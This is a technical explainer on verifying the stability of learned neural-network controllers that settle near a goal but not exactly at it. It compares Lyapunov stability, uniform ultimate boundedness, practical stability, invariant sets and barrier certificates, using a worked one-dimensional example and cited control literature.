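# Stability guarantees for learned controllers that settle near a goal but not at it

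## What does it mean for a controller to settle near its goal?

A feedback controller is a device or program that measures the state of a physical system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and computes an action meant to bring the system to a goal state and keep it there. For most of the history of control engineering, people derived controllers from equations. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm instead tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the weights of a neural network to increase the total numerical reward it collects. The resulting networks are often good but slightly inaccurate controllers. They bring the system close to the goal, then hold it a little to one side or let it rock back and forth across the goal without coming to rest.

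For many purposes, it hardly matters if a controller settles near its goal instead of at it. But such a controller does not satisfy asymptotic stability, the standard guarantee in control theory, which requires the system to converge exactly to the goal. It needs a weaker guarantee. There are several, and they differ in what they guarantee and how hard they are to check.

Controllers that settle near a goal but not at it are older than neural networks. Engineers call the gap that remains after a system has settled the steady-state error. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the example of a mobile robot driving up a slope under a controller whose force is proportional to the speed error. The robot needs a constant force to hold any speed on the slope, but the controller produces force only while there is an error. The robot therefore settles at a steady speed below the one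 its operator asked for.

### Plant, policy and closed loop

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. In discrete time the plant obeys

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)),

where x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is the action and f stands for the physics. A policy π is the function, here a neural network, that maps the current state to an action. Putting u(k) = π(x(k)) into the plant gives the closed loop,

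x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))),

which has no free input left, so that the starting state determines the whole trajectory. In continuous time the closed loop is the differential equation dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), and rates of change take the place of differences between steps.

Many algorithms train a random policy, which draws its action from a probability distribution, but engineers usually turn off the randomness before using the policy. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart. On the real machine, they kept the mean of the distribution and dropped the standard deviation. Their network consists of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. This makes the network piecewise affine, meaning that the state space divides into flat-sided pieces and on each piece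 the action is a matrix times the state plus a constant. A policy is fixed if nobody may change its weights during verification, perhaps because it has already passed its tests.

### Equilibrium and asymptotic stability

An equilibrium is a state at which the closed loop remains, so f(x, π(x)) = x. The coordinates are usually shifted so that the goal is the origin, x = 0. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the usual definitions, assuming the origin is an equilibrium. The origin is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < δ implies ‖x(k)‖ < ε at all later steps. It is attractive if every trajectory that starts near enough converges to it, and asymptotically stable if it is both stable and attractive. Its region of attraction is the set of states from which trajectories converge to it.

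The definition is strict because it must hold for every ε, however small. A controller that holds a machine within a millimetre of its target, but no closer, fails it when ε is a tenth of a millimetre.

A trained network does not necessarily make the goal an equilibrium. *Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (2025) includes a calculation for a learned flight controller in which the tracking error is still changing when it equals zero, so if the loop settles at all, it settles somewhere else. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by subtracting the network's output at the goal from its current output and adding the action that holds the plant at the goal. This is sensible when designing a policy, but it changes the policy, so someone who must verify a fixed one cannot use it.

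### Lyapunov functions

Following every trajectory for ever is impossible, so proofs of stability go by another route. A Lyapunov function is a continuous function V of the state with

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for x ≠ 0, and V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for x ≠ 0.

If a Lyapunov function V exists on a region around the origin, the origin is asymptotically stable. V is like height in a bowl whose lowest point is the goal. The states of height at most c form a sublevel set. Height never rises along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts in a low sublevel set stays there. Any ball around the goal, however small, contains a low enough sublevel set, so the goal is stable.

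The values V(x(k)) keep falling and cannot go below zero, so they approach some limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would stay forever in a closed shell that excludes the origin. On that shell, V falls by at least some fixed γ > 0 at each step, so it would eventually drop below c, which is a contradiction. Therefore c is zero, and the state converges to the goal.

In discrete time, a state can jump over the rim of the bowl in a single step and land in another place where V is low. The proof in Bof and colleagues does not address this possibility. Continuity of the closed loop rules it out close to the origin, but Yang and colleagues want large regions, so they add the condition that the next state must also lie in the box of states under examination.

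A Lyapunov function is one kind of certificate. A certificate is a function or set with properties that can be checked over a single step and that imply a statement about all trajectories over infinitely many steps.

### What a verifier does, and what sampling does not

The decrease condition must hold at all of the infinitely many states in a region. A verifier is a program that proves an inequality for all of them, returns a counterexample, or stops without an answer. Yang and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, which computes a guaranteed lower bound, over a whole box of states, on a quantity that must not be negative. If the bound is not negative, the condition is verified for that box. Otherwise, the program splits the box into smaller ones, where the bounds tend to be tighter, and bounds each one.

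Testing the inequality at sampled states takes much less computation but proves much less. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, distinguish verification from falsification, which is a search for violations. Finding no violations does not prove that none exist. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, tested a relaxed decrease condition for fixed policies at 10,000 states of a pendulum and 1,000,000 states of a cart with a pole, and it held at every one.

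That is good evidence about typical states, but sampling can miss a small patch of violations. The cart and pole have four state variables, so a patch that spans a thirtieth of the range in each fills only 1/810,000 of the volume. A million uniform samples miss such a patch about 29 percent of the time. For a policy that hovers, the patch to worry about is a small one around the goal.

### A running example

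Take a plant whose state is a single number,

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k).

Left alone, it drifts away from zero by a further fifth at every step. The policy is

u = −0.7x − 0.05·clip(1000x, −1, 1),

where clip(z, −1, 1) is z itself between −1 and 1 and the nearer limit outside. A small ReLU network computes this exactly, because clip(z, −1, 1) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1. That takes two units, and the term −0.7x takes two more.

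The term −0.7x is an ordinary proportional controller. The other term is a softened switch. It pushes towards zero with a constant strength of 0.05, except within 0.001 of the goal, where it changes steeply from one direction to the other. Trained policies can approximate such a switch. Xu and Tran note that maximising cumulative reward in a discretised control problem tends to produce "bang-bang" control, which jumps between the extremes. Their separate policy for swinging the pole up went nearly from −10 to +10 volts in under 0.05 seconds and broke a wheel of the cart, though this happened during the swing-up and not at the goal.

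Plant and policy together give the closed loop

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.05·clip(1000x(k), −1, 1).

Zero is the only equilibrium. Within 0.001 of zero, the clip has no effect and the closed loop is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 50x(k) = −49.5x(k). Each step in this range moves the state to the other side of the goal and 49.5 times as far away, so the equilibrium is unstable.

Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, give a test for this situation, a linear plant under a ReLU policy. On the piece of the state space around the goal, the constant part of the action must be zero, and all eigenvalues of the closed-loop matrix must be smaller than 1 in absolute value. The example meets the first requirement but not the second, because it has an eigenvalue of −49.5. Karg and Lucia add that neural controllers in general do not meet these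 two requirements.

Further out the picture is quite different. Beyond 0.001 the closed loop halves the state and then shifts it by 0.05 in the direction of the goal, overshooting if the state is small. Here are two trajectories, one from far away and one from almost on the goal:

| Step | Start at 1 | Start at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.00495 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.0475 |
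| 3 | 0.0375 | −0.0262 |
| 4 | −0.0313 | 0.0369 |
| 5 | 0.0344 | −0.0316 |
| 6 | −0.0328 | 0.0342 |

Both approach the same oscillation. A two-step oscillation between a and −a requires 0.5a − 0.05 = −a, so a = 1/30. If a state's distance d from zero is between 0.001 and 0.098, the next state has the opposite sign and distance 0.05 − 0.5d. This new distance is in the same range, and its difference from 1/30 is half what it was, so the trajectory approaches the oscillation. Larger states shrink until they enter that range or land within 0.001 of zero. In the second case, the factor −49.5 moves them back out unless they are exactly zero. The starting states that end exactly at zero are 0, ±0.1, ±0.3, ±0.7, ±1.5 and so on, where each distance is twice the previous one plus 0.1. All other starting states end in the oscillation.

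So no Lyapunov function for the origin can exist. On any region that contains the oscillation, V would have to satisfy both V(−1/30) < V(1/30) and V(1/30) < V(−1/30). A Lyapunov function on a tiny region around zero would imply that the origin is stable, but x² grows by a factor of about 2,450 per step there, so the origin is unstable by the instability theorem in Bof and colleagues.

Sampling could easily miss states where the decrease condition fails. With the candidate V = x² on [−1, 1], the condition holds at all twenty grid points ±0.1, ±0.2, up to ±1. A verifier working on the whole interval would also have to cover x = 0.02, where the condition fails because the successor is −0.04, which is farther from zero.

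The same candidate works away from the goal, and a verifier can prove it. From any state between 0.3 and 1, the next state is at most 0.45. That bound is not below 0.3, the smallest state in the interval, so a single comparison over the whole interval is inconclusive. If the verifier splits the interval at 0.65, the next state is at most 0.275 from the lower part, which is below 0.3, and at most 0.45 from the upper part, which is below 0.65. The check therefore succeeds on both parts.

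This controller can reasonably be called a success. It brings a state that starts at 1 to within 0.04 of the goal in three steps and keeps it there, whereas without the controller the state would reach 38 after twenty steps.

### Trained policies in practice

Real policies behave in much the same way. In *Adviser-Actor-Critic* by Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), a learned policy did not bring a real quadcopter to a commanded roll angle of 5° until the researchers added a corrector from classical control. Long and colleagues also remark that such policies often stop near the origin. This behaviour is not universal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025) report a steady-state error of 0.00 for four learning methods on two simulated benchmarks, but their reward also penalised accumulated error, and they give the error to only two decimal places.

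The reward is one likely reason a learned controller settles near its goal but not at it. Xu and Tran rewarded their balancing policy whenever the cart was within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pole within 0.2 radians of upright, so the policy earned as much for letting the pole rock inside those limits as for holding it still. Squared-error rewards penalise even small errors, but *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) cites earlier findings that they too can leave notable steady-state errors, presumably because squaring a small error makes the penalty very small.

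A policy that settles near its goal but not at it can still be useful. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a frozen policy to control the height of the plasma in a fusion device, where any vertical displacement grows exponentially without control. In seven representative discharges, the mean absolute error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, comparable to that of the controller already in service.

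### What a weaker guarantee can specify

A guarantee for a controller that settles near its goal can specify how close the state gets to the goal, from which starting states, by when, and whether it stays that close forever.

The task determines the goal region, which is the set of states that count as close enough to the goal. A guarantee must also specify which starting states it covers, because few policies work from every state. Xu and Tran trained their balancing policy from starts within 0.08 of zero in each state variable, and on the machine it recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. Xing and colleagues define the settling time of their simulated plasma as the first moment from which the error stays within 5 millimetres for 20 milliseconds. This criterion allows a deadline for settling, but it doesn't guarantee that the error stays within 5 millimetres after those 20 milliseconds.

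Permanence is the hardest of the four to judge from experiments. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022) describes policies whose only equilibrium lies away from the goal. Training rewards them for holding the state near the goal throughout each episode, but afterward the state drifts to the equilibrium. A test run no longer than the training episodes would miss this drift.

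## What do practical stability and ultimate boundedness promise?

Control theory has long had guarantees for systems that settle near a goal but not at it, and two of the best known are uniform ultimate boundedness and practical stability. Both require the state to come close to the goal and stay close, but neither requires the goal to be an equilibrium. Ultimate boundedness requires only that some bound exists, whereas practical stability starts from tolerances an engineer has already chosen.

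### Uniform ultimate boundedness

A closed loop is uniformly ultimately bounded, with ultimate bound b, if there is a radius r > 0 such that

for every a < r there is a time T such that ‖x(0)‖ ≤ a implies ‖x(k)‖ ≤ b for all k ≥ T.

The order of these phrases matters. The bound b comes first, so it is one number for the whole closed loop. The time T comes after a, so it may be longer when a is larger, but all starts within a share the same T. After T, the state stays within b forever.

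Hassan Khalil's textbook *Nonlinear Systems, 3rd edition* has a section on the subject, and the slides *Nonlinear Control Lecture # 10 Time Varying and Perturbed Systems* set out the theory. In the slides, "uniformly" means that T does not depend on when the system starts, and the word is dropped for systems whose laws do not change with time. A fixed policy on an unchanging plant is such a system, but the reinforcement-learning literature still uses the word, usually in the abbreviation UUB.

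In the running example, b = 0.0495 works for every a. Every trajectory that starts within 1 of the goal is within 0.0495 of it from step 3 onwards, and every trajectory that starts within 10 is that close from step 7 onwards.

Controllers that settle near a goal but not at it are familiar from classical engineering. A controller that switches abruptly between two actions can excite vibrations in the plant, so engineers often replace the jump with a steep ramp, called a boundary layer. According to GlobalSpec's *Systems and Control*, the closed loop may then be only uniformly ultimately bounded instead of asymptotically stable. The clip term in the running example is such a ramp.

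The definition puts no limit on the size of b. If a closed-loop system's state never goes more than 1,000 units from the goal, the system is uniformly ultimately bounded (UUB) with b = 1,000 and T = 0, even if the task calls for an accuracy of a tenth of a unit. So saying that a controller "is UUB" tells the reader very little without a value for b.

Ultimate boundedness also doesn't restrict what the state does before T. The state could go far outside its safe range, return, and still satisfy the definition. In *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, Talukder and Kumar (2021) criticize a series of earlier learning methods for proving ultimate boundedness without including a way to keep the whole trajectory inside a safe domain.

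### Practical stability

Joseph LaSalle and Solomon Lefschetz proposed practical stability in 1961. They wrote that speaking of practical stability first requires deciding how near the desired state the system has to operate, how large the perturbations will be, and how well the initial conditions can be controlled (quoted in Vanualailai, Nakagiri and Soma, 2001, *Practical Stability of Hopfield-type Neural Networks*).

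Given two radii λ < A, chosen in advance, the system is practically stable if every trajectory that starts within λ stays within A at all times. A second property requires every trajectory that starts within λ to be within a radius B from time T onwards, where B and T are also chosen in advance. Vanualailai and colleagues call a system strongly uniformly practically stable if it has both properties for every starting time. The radius A limits how far a trajectory can stray before it settles, which ultimate boundedness does not.

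Suppose an engineer wants every trajectory in the running example that starts within λ = 1 to stay within A = 1.1, and to be within B = 0.05 from step 3 onward. Without disturbances, the controller passes because the worst case is 0.0495. If an outside force adds up to 0.0004 to the state at each step, the worst case grows to 0.0499 and the controller still passes. With a force of up to 0.001, it fails. The force can push a state resting at zero to 0.001, the policy then sends it to −0.0495, and the force can push it further to −0.0505. Because the result depends on the size of the disturbance, LaSalle and Lefschetz wanted to settle that size beforehand.

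Practical stability is neither weaker nor stronger than ordinary stability, as Vanualailai and colleagues remark. The running example meets the tolerances above even though its equilibrium is unstable. Conversely, zero is asymptotically stable for the closed loop x(k+1) = 10⁶x(k)³, but only starts within 0.001 of it converge. A start at 0.01 goes to 1 and then to a million, so the system is not practically stable with λ = 0.02 for any reasonable A. Asymptotic stability can hold on a neighborhood too small to cover the starting states an engineer has to allow for.

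### The later meaning of "practical"

Control theorists also use "practical" in a later sense, for a family of controllers with a tuning parameter. They show that for any neighborhood of the goal, however small, some value of the parameter makes the trajectories end up inside it. In the running example, the parameter could be the strength of the switch, 0.05. Reducing it to 0.005 would shrink the oscillation from 1/30 to 1/300.

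Someone verifying a fixed policy cannot do this. Training has already set the strength of the switch, and that strength determines the size of the neighborhood. The verifier can only find that size and compare it with what the task requires.

Even for designers, the freedom to shrink the neighborhood can be smaller than it looks. Li, Swensen and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems*, train a network to imitate a predictive controller, and they tried the method on a simulated pendulum and a real drone. At every step the predictive controller linearises the plant and chooses an action together with a matrix P. The distance from the target, weighted by P,

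V = √((x − x̄)ᵀP(x − x̄)),

must fall by at least θ‖x − x̄‖ in the linearised model, where x̄ is the target and θ is a number the designer picks. For this controller they state that the error ends up within

σ = 3√λ̄ · δ/θ,

where δ is a limit on the linearisation error and λ̄ is the largest eigenvalue that P ever has. They conclude that the designer can make σ arbitrarily small by raising θ, though they found that the optimisation becomes numerically ill-conditioned when θ is large.

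However, λ̄ has to grow with θ. V is never negative, so it can fall by θ‖x − x̄‖ only if it is at least that large. Since V is at most √λ̄ · ‖x − x̄‖, we need √λ̄ ≥ θ, and so σ cannot be less than 3δ for any choice of θ. The linearisation error over the operating region limits the accuracy in this formula, and tuning θ does not reduce that error.

### From decrease to a bound in continuous time

The usual proof of ultimate boundedness uses a Lyapunov-like function V and a large sublevel set {V ≤ v₀} where the trajectories start. The proof assumes that V decreases at every state in this set that is at distance μ or more from the goal. Within distance μ of the goal, V need not decrease.

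A trajectory that enters the ball of radius μ may leave it again, so the ultimate bound can be larger than μ. To find a bound, take the smallest sublevel set of V that contains the ball. This set is {V ≤ ε}, where ε is the largest value of V in the ball. V decreases along trajectories at the edge of the set, so no trajectory can leave it. Between the levels ε and v₀, V decreases at some minimum rate κ > 0, so every trajectory that starts in {V ≤ v₀} is inside {V ≤ ε} after at most (v₀ − ε)/κ. This time limit is the same for all these starts, as the definition requires. The ultimate bound b is the distance from the goal to the farthest point of {V ≤ ε}.

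If V is a bowl whose height lies between p‖x‖² and q‖x‖², then ε is at most qμ², and the farthest point is at most

b = μ√(q/p)

away. A round bowl has p = q and costs nothing extra. A long, narrow one can make b many times larger than μ.

The *Nonlinear Control* lecture works through a system that behaves like a damped spring under an unknown force. The force is never larger than d, and the spring weakens as it stretches. With a suitable V, the rate of change of V is at most

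−0.4‖x‖² + 1.166d‖x‖.

The first term comes from the damping and the spring, the second from the force. The second can exceed the first only when ‖x‖ is below 2.92d. Reserving a tenth of the first term, as in the lecture, so that V falls at a definite rate raises the radius to μ = 3.24d. The sublevel sets are elongated, with p = 0.289 and q = 0.985, which multiplies the radius by 1.85 and gives b = 5.98d, valid as long as d is less than 0.228.

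For d = 0.1 the bound is about 0.6. A constant force of 0.1 would hold the spring only about 0.1 from its rest position, so for that force the bound is about six times too large. The bound also covers forces that change direction at the worst moments, which explains part of the gap. Some of the rest comes from the choice of V, and a different V would give a different b for the same spring.

### The jump in discrete time

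In continuous time a trajectory has to pass through the edge of a set to get out of it. In discrete time it can jump over the edge. Consider a closed loop in which V = |x| falls at all states farther than 0.01 from the goal, but which has the repeating cycle

0.005 → 0.05 → 0.03 → 0.005.

The decrease condition holds at 0.05 and 0.03, and it does not apply at 0.005, which is inside the ball. Yet the state returns to 0.05 every third step. The smallest sublevel set that contains the ball is the ball itself, and the trajectory keeps leaving it.

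So the bound must also cover every state reachable from the ball in one step. Let F be the closed-loop map, let ν be the largest value of V(F(x)) over all x in the ball, and let ℓ be the larger of ε and ν. A state in the ball moves to a level of at most ν, which is at most ℓ, and a state outside the ball but inside {V ≤ ℓ} moves to a lower level than it had. The set {V ≤ ℓ} is therefore forward invariant. Trajectories that start outside it enter after a finite number of steps because V decreases until they do.

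ν alone could replace ℓ, since a trajectory that enters the ball is at level ν or below one step later. For a fixed policy, finding ν means maximising a known function, evaluated one step ahead, over a small ball.

The value of ν depends greatly on how it is estimated. In the running example, V = |x| falls exactly when |x| is greater than 1/30, because a state at distance d between 0.001 and 0.1 moves to distance 0.05 − 0.5d. If μ = 0.034, just above that threshold, then ν = 0.0495, the farthest from the goal that a state in the ball of radius μ can land after one step. A state at distance 0.001 lands there.

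A cruder method multiplies the radius of the ball by the steepest slope of the closed loop. This gives 0.034 × 49.5 = 1.68, which is farther from the goal than the starting point of 1 in the earlier table. The estimate is so large because it uses the slope of 49.5 for the whole ball, although the loop is that steep only within 0.001 of the goal. Trained networks can also be steep in small regions, and an estimate from a single slope constant then treats them as equally steep everywhere.

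### Why the bound is 0.0495 and not 1/30

Every trajectory of the running example ends either at zero or in the oscillation between 1/30 and −1/30. The limsup of |x(k)|, the largest distance from zero that the trajectory keeps returning to or approaching, is therefore at most 1/30 for every starting point. An ultimate bound of 1/30, or 0.034 to be safe, would seem natural.

But no number below 0.0495 is a uniform ultimate bound. Suppose the state starts at distance 0.001/49.5ⁿ from the goal. Each step multiplies the distance by 49.5, so the state is at distance 0.001 after n steps and 0.0495 one step later. With n = 5, it starts about 3.4 × 10⁻¹² from the goal and reaches 0.0495 at step 6. A larger n delays this further, so for any time T, some trajectory that starts within distance a of the goal reaches 0.0495 after T.

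Each of these trajectories eventually settles within 0.034, but there is no single time by which all of them have done so.

An initial distance as small as 10⁻¹² could arise in an obvious test, which is to put a machine at its goal and switch the controller on. The initial distance is then whatever tiny error remains. In the example, the state takes only a few steps to move noticeably away from the goal because the equilibrium is highly unstable. If the distance grew by 1 percent per step instead, a state that began 10⁻¹² from the goal would take about 2,080 steps to reach 0.001. To an engineer who watched for a thousand steps, the controller would appear to hold its goal perfectly.

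The distinction does not matter if the task's tolerance is 0.05. If the tolerance is 0.04, the controller meets it in the long run from every start, but no one can give a time after which it is guaranteed to do so.

### When the decrease has an error term

Often one can prove a decrease only up to some constant error:

V(x(k+1)) ≤ (1 − α)V(x(k)) + c, with 0 < α ≤ 1 and c ≥ 0.

In each step V loses at least the fraction α of its value and gains at most c. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

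V(x(1)) ≤ (1 − α)V(x(0)) + c,

V(x(2)) ≤ (1 − α)²V(x(0)) + c + (1 − α)c,

and after k steps

V(x(k)) ≤ (1 − α)ᵏV(x(0)) + (c/α)(1 − (1 − α)ᵏ).

As k grows, the powers of 1 − α tend to zero and the right-hand side tends to c/α, so limsup V ≤ c/α. At this level, the loss αV equals the gain c. V may approach c/α without reaching it, so an ultimate bound must be slightly larger than c/α. The time V takes to fall below that bound depends only on α, c, the margin above c/α and the starting value of V, so it is uniform.

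The same calculation works in continuous time. Vanualailai and colleagues start from dV/dt ≤ −αV + β and arrive at β/α. They apply it to a network of two artificial neurons under oscillating inputs of size 1 and 2, and find that trajectories that start within a radius of just over 104 stay there. The radius is large mainly because one neuron acts on the other with strength 100, and the estimate treats that influence as always pushing outwards, whatever its sign. Without any inputs, the same estimate would still give 102.

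The constant c usually stands for a disturbance or an error in the model. Suppose that V shrinks by the fraction α at each step in a model of the closed loop, that the real next state is never more than δ away from the modelled one, and that V changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then c = Lδ, and V ends up at Lδ/α or below. Slower convergence raises this bound, from 2Lδ when α = 0.5 to 100Lδ when α = 0.01.

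Yin, De Persis and colleagues (2025) show a result of this type for plants with partly unknown dynamics in *Neural network based control of unknown nonlinear systems via contraction analysis*. They fit a neural network to data from the plant and show that if trajectories of the fitted model converge towards one another, the real trajectories converge to a neighborhood of the plant's equilibrium. The approximation error of the fit determines the size of the neighborhood. The equilibrium is unknown and may not be the goal. For a policy that settles with an offset, the radius around the goal is therefore the neighborhood's radius plus the distance between the equilibrium and the goal.

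For the running example, the inequality gives a valid bound, but one about twice the smallest ultimate bound. With V = |x|, the next distance is at most 0.5|x| + 0.05, so α = 0.5, c = 0.05 and the bound is c/α = 0.1. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the switch as a disturbance of size 0.05 that might push in either direction. If the switch always pushed outwards, the state would settle at 0.1, but it pushes towards the goal, which the inequality doesn't account for.

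One more calculation recovers the loss. By the rough bound from c/α, the state ends up within, say, 0.101 of the goal. Maximising exactly over that interval gives the farthest the state can be from the goal one step later. This distance is 0.0495, which is the smallest ultimate bound.

The inequality also repairs a gap in the argument of Li and colleagues. They show that V falls whenever the error is greater than σ and conclude that the error ends up within σ. In discrete time this does not follow, as the cycle through 0.05 shows. But their estimate for the change in V, which is at most 3√λ̄ · δ − θ‖x − x̄‖, contains more than they use. Since V is at most √λ̄ · ‖x − x̄‖, it implies the inequality above with

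α = θ/√λ̄ and c = 3√λ̄ · δ.

So limsup V is at most 3λ̄δ/θ. If the eigenvalues of P never fall below some λ̲ > 0, the error itself ends up within σ√(λ̄/λ̲). This is their bound, σ, times the same kind of shape factor that appeared for the spring, and it may be much larger than σ if the sublevel sets of V are elongated.

### Boundedness claims in reinforcement learning

Many papers on adaptive control and reinforcement learning prove that errors are uniformly ultimately bounded (UUB). The usual reason is that a network can only approximate the ideal value function or the unknown dynamics. The approximation error never vanishes, so the Lyapunov function V is guaranteed to decrease only outside some ball.

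*Safe reinforcement learning control for continuous-time nonlinear systems without a backup controller* (2022) proves a typical theorem. Its controller has an actor, which computes the action, and a critic, which estimates future costs. If five assumptions and two conditions on the gains hold, and the signals keep varying enough to reveal the right weights, then the state and the errors in the actor's and critic's weights are uniformly ultimately bounded. The theorem gives no numerical values for these bounds, and the weight errors are measured from ideal weights that are unknown.

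Such a theorem covers a plant together with a learning rule. The proof requires the weights to keep changing in a particular way while the controller runs, so the theorem no longer applies once someone freezes the policy. Talukder and Kumar add that several of the methods they reviewed use controllers that are linear in hand-made features, and that these methods do not extend to networks with several nonlinear layers.

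When a paper does write out its bounds, they tend to contain quantities the user cannot measure. *Simultaneous Identification and Optimal Tracking Control of Unknown Continuous Time Nonlinear System* (2020) gives the bound on the weight error as a quotient. The derivation limits one factor to between 0.478 and 1, but others, such as the error constant b_N, have no numerical values.

The tracking controller of Yao, Si and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Reliable Designs of Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning Tracking Control for Euler-Lagrange Systems*, shows where such letters come from. Its position error e₁ obeys

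e₁(k+1) = c₁e₁(k) + he₂(k),

where h is the time step, c₁ is a design constant and e₂ is a second error, related to velocity. If |c₁| < 1, the c/α argument gives limsup ‖e₁‖ ≤ h · limsup ‖e₂‖/(1 − |c₁|). So far everything on the right is known except e₂. But e₂ depends in turn on the machine's inertia, on the network's approximation error and on an outside disturbance. The inertia is unknown, and Yao and colleagues assume that the disturbance has some finite limit without saying what it is. Nobody can compute b from this, or compare it with a tolerance, until someone supplies those figures.

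For some purposes, any finite bound is enough. Mahmud, Nivison and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, want to keep each state variable between two limits. They replace the variable x with a new variable s that goes to infinity as x approaches a limit, and they prove practical stability for s. With limits of ±0.5, x = 0.5 tanh(s/2), so any finite bound on s keeps x strictly inside its limits. For accuracy near the goal, however, the size of the bound matters. A bound of 5 on s only places x within 0.493 of zero, which is hardly better than the limits themselves.

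These bounds can be computed in simple cases. In *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how the probability distribution of a system's states approaches a target distribution. Learning and estimation errors add a constant to their decrease condition, much like c, so the decrease holds only outside a residual set around the target. They compute the error terms and residual sets for a linear system with one state variable. They also trained policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but state that they have not established the certificates for those policies.

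Han, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement learning control of constrained dynamic systems with uniformly ultimate boundedness*, avoid the unknown constants by having the designer choose the bound before training. Their theorem replaces the decrease condition at every state with one inequality about an average over states, which they estimate from sampled trajectories. The theorem assumes that the distribution of states converges to the same one from every start. This approach at least gives a b that one can compare with what the task requires. But an average over long runs is a poor substitute for a statement about all starts. In the running example, the late excursion to 0.0495 lasts a single step and makes up almost none of a long trajectory, so sampled averages would give little reason to doubt a bound of 0.04.

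A guarantee about an average also has to average the right quantity. In *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier guarantees from data relied on infinite data, and they derive one for a finite number of trajectories. However, they aim to guarantee mean square stability, which requires the expected squared distance from the goal to tend to zero. In the running example it tends to 1/900 from almost every start, so the system is not mean square stable, however many trajectories one collects.

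## What does an invariant set around the goal prove?

A set S of states is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in S stays in S forever. The proof of an ultimate bound uses a forward invariant sublevel set of V, then uses the decrease of V to show that trajectories starting farther out reach that set. Forward invariance alone does not show that trajectories starting outside S ever reach it. It requires neither an equilibrium at the goal nor a function that decreases along trajectories, so a set around the goal can be forward invariant even if the policy keeps moving the system back and forth across the goal.

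### The one-step test

Let F be the closed-loop map, as before, and let F(S) be the set of states that the loop reaches in one step from S. Then S is forward invariant exactly when

F(S) ⊆ S.

The proof is by induction. If x(0) is in S, then x(1) is in F(S) and therefore in S. The same argument puts x(2) in S, and so on for all later steps. Conversely, if some state in S has its successor outside S, the trajectory from that state leaves S in one step. The one-step condition that F(S) lies in S is therefore equivalent to every trajectory that starts in S staying there for all time.

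In the running example, consider an interval [−r, r] with r > 0. If r is below 0.001, the loop multiplies every state in the interval by −49.5, so the endpoints leave it. If r is 0.001 or more, the interval contains the state 0.001, whose successor is −0.0495, so r must be at least 0.0495. Setting r = 0.0495 is enough, because states between 0.001 and 0.0495 land between −0.0495 and −0.02525. Apart from the single point 0, the smallest symmetric invariant interval is therefore [−0.0495, 0.0495]. Its half-width equals the smallest uniform ultimate bound, and the jump from 0.001 to −0.0495 determines both.

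An invariant set that leaves out the goal can be tighter. For example, the set of states whose distance d from zero is between 0.03 and 0.04 is also invariant, because the next distance, 0.05 − 0.5d, is between 0.03 and 0.035. A trajectory that starts in this set stays within 0.04 of the goal. When a policy settles in an oscillation or with an offset, the tightest invariant sets surround the states where it settles, which need not include the goal.

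*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out that in continuous time it is enough to verify that V decreases in an arbitrarily thin band around the edge of a sublevel set. In discrete time, a state can jump over the band, so the verifier has to cover the whole set, including the small region around the goal where the policy is steepest.

### True and uninformative

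An invariant set around the goal guarantees that states starting in the set stay in it, but not that they stay near the goal or move toward it. In the example, every interval [−r, r] with r of 0.0495 or more is invariant, including [−1000, 1000]. If the controller instead cancels all motion, the closed loop is x(k+1) = x(k), and every set is invariant even though no state gets closer to the goal.

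An invariant set thus proves closeness to the goal only if it is small, and a small set covers only the trajectories already in it. In the running example, which starts at x(0) = 1, any invariant set that contains the start must extend to 1. The set [−0.0495, 0.0495] would satisfy a tolerance of 0.05, but it does not contain the start.

### Barrier certificates

Engineers usually want invariance for the sake of safety. They name a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states, and want a proof that no trajectory leads from one to the other. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed to prove this with a single function B of the state. In continuous time their conditions are

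- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state,
- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state,
- dB/dt ≤ 0 along the closed loop at every state where B(x) = 0.

B starts at or below zero, and the third condition is meant to keep it from rising above zero. The surface B = 0 then separates the trajectories from the unsafe states, without anyone having to compute the trajectories.

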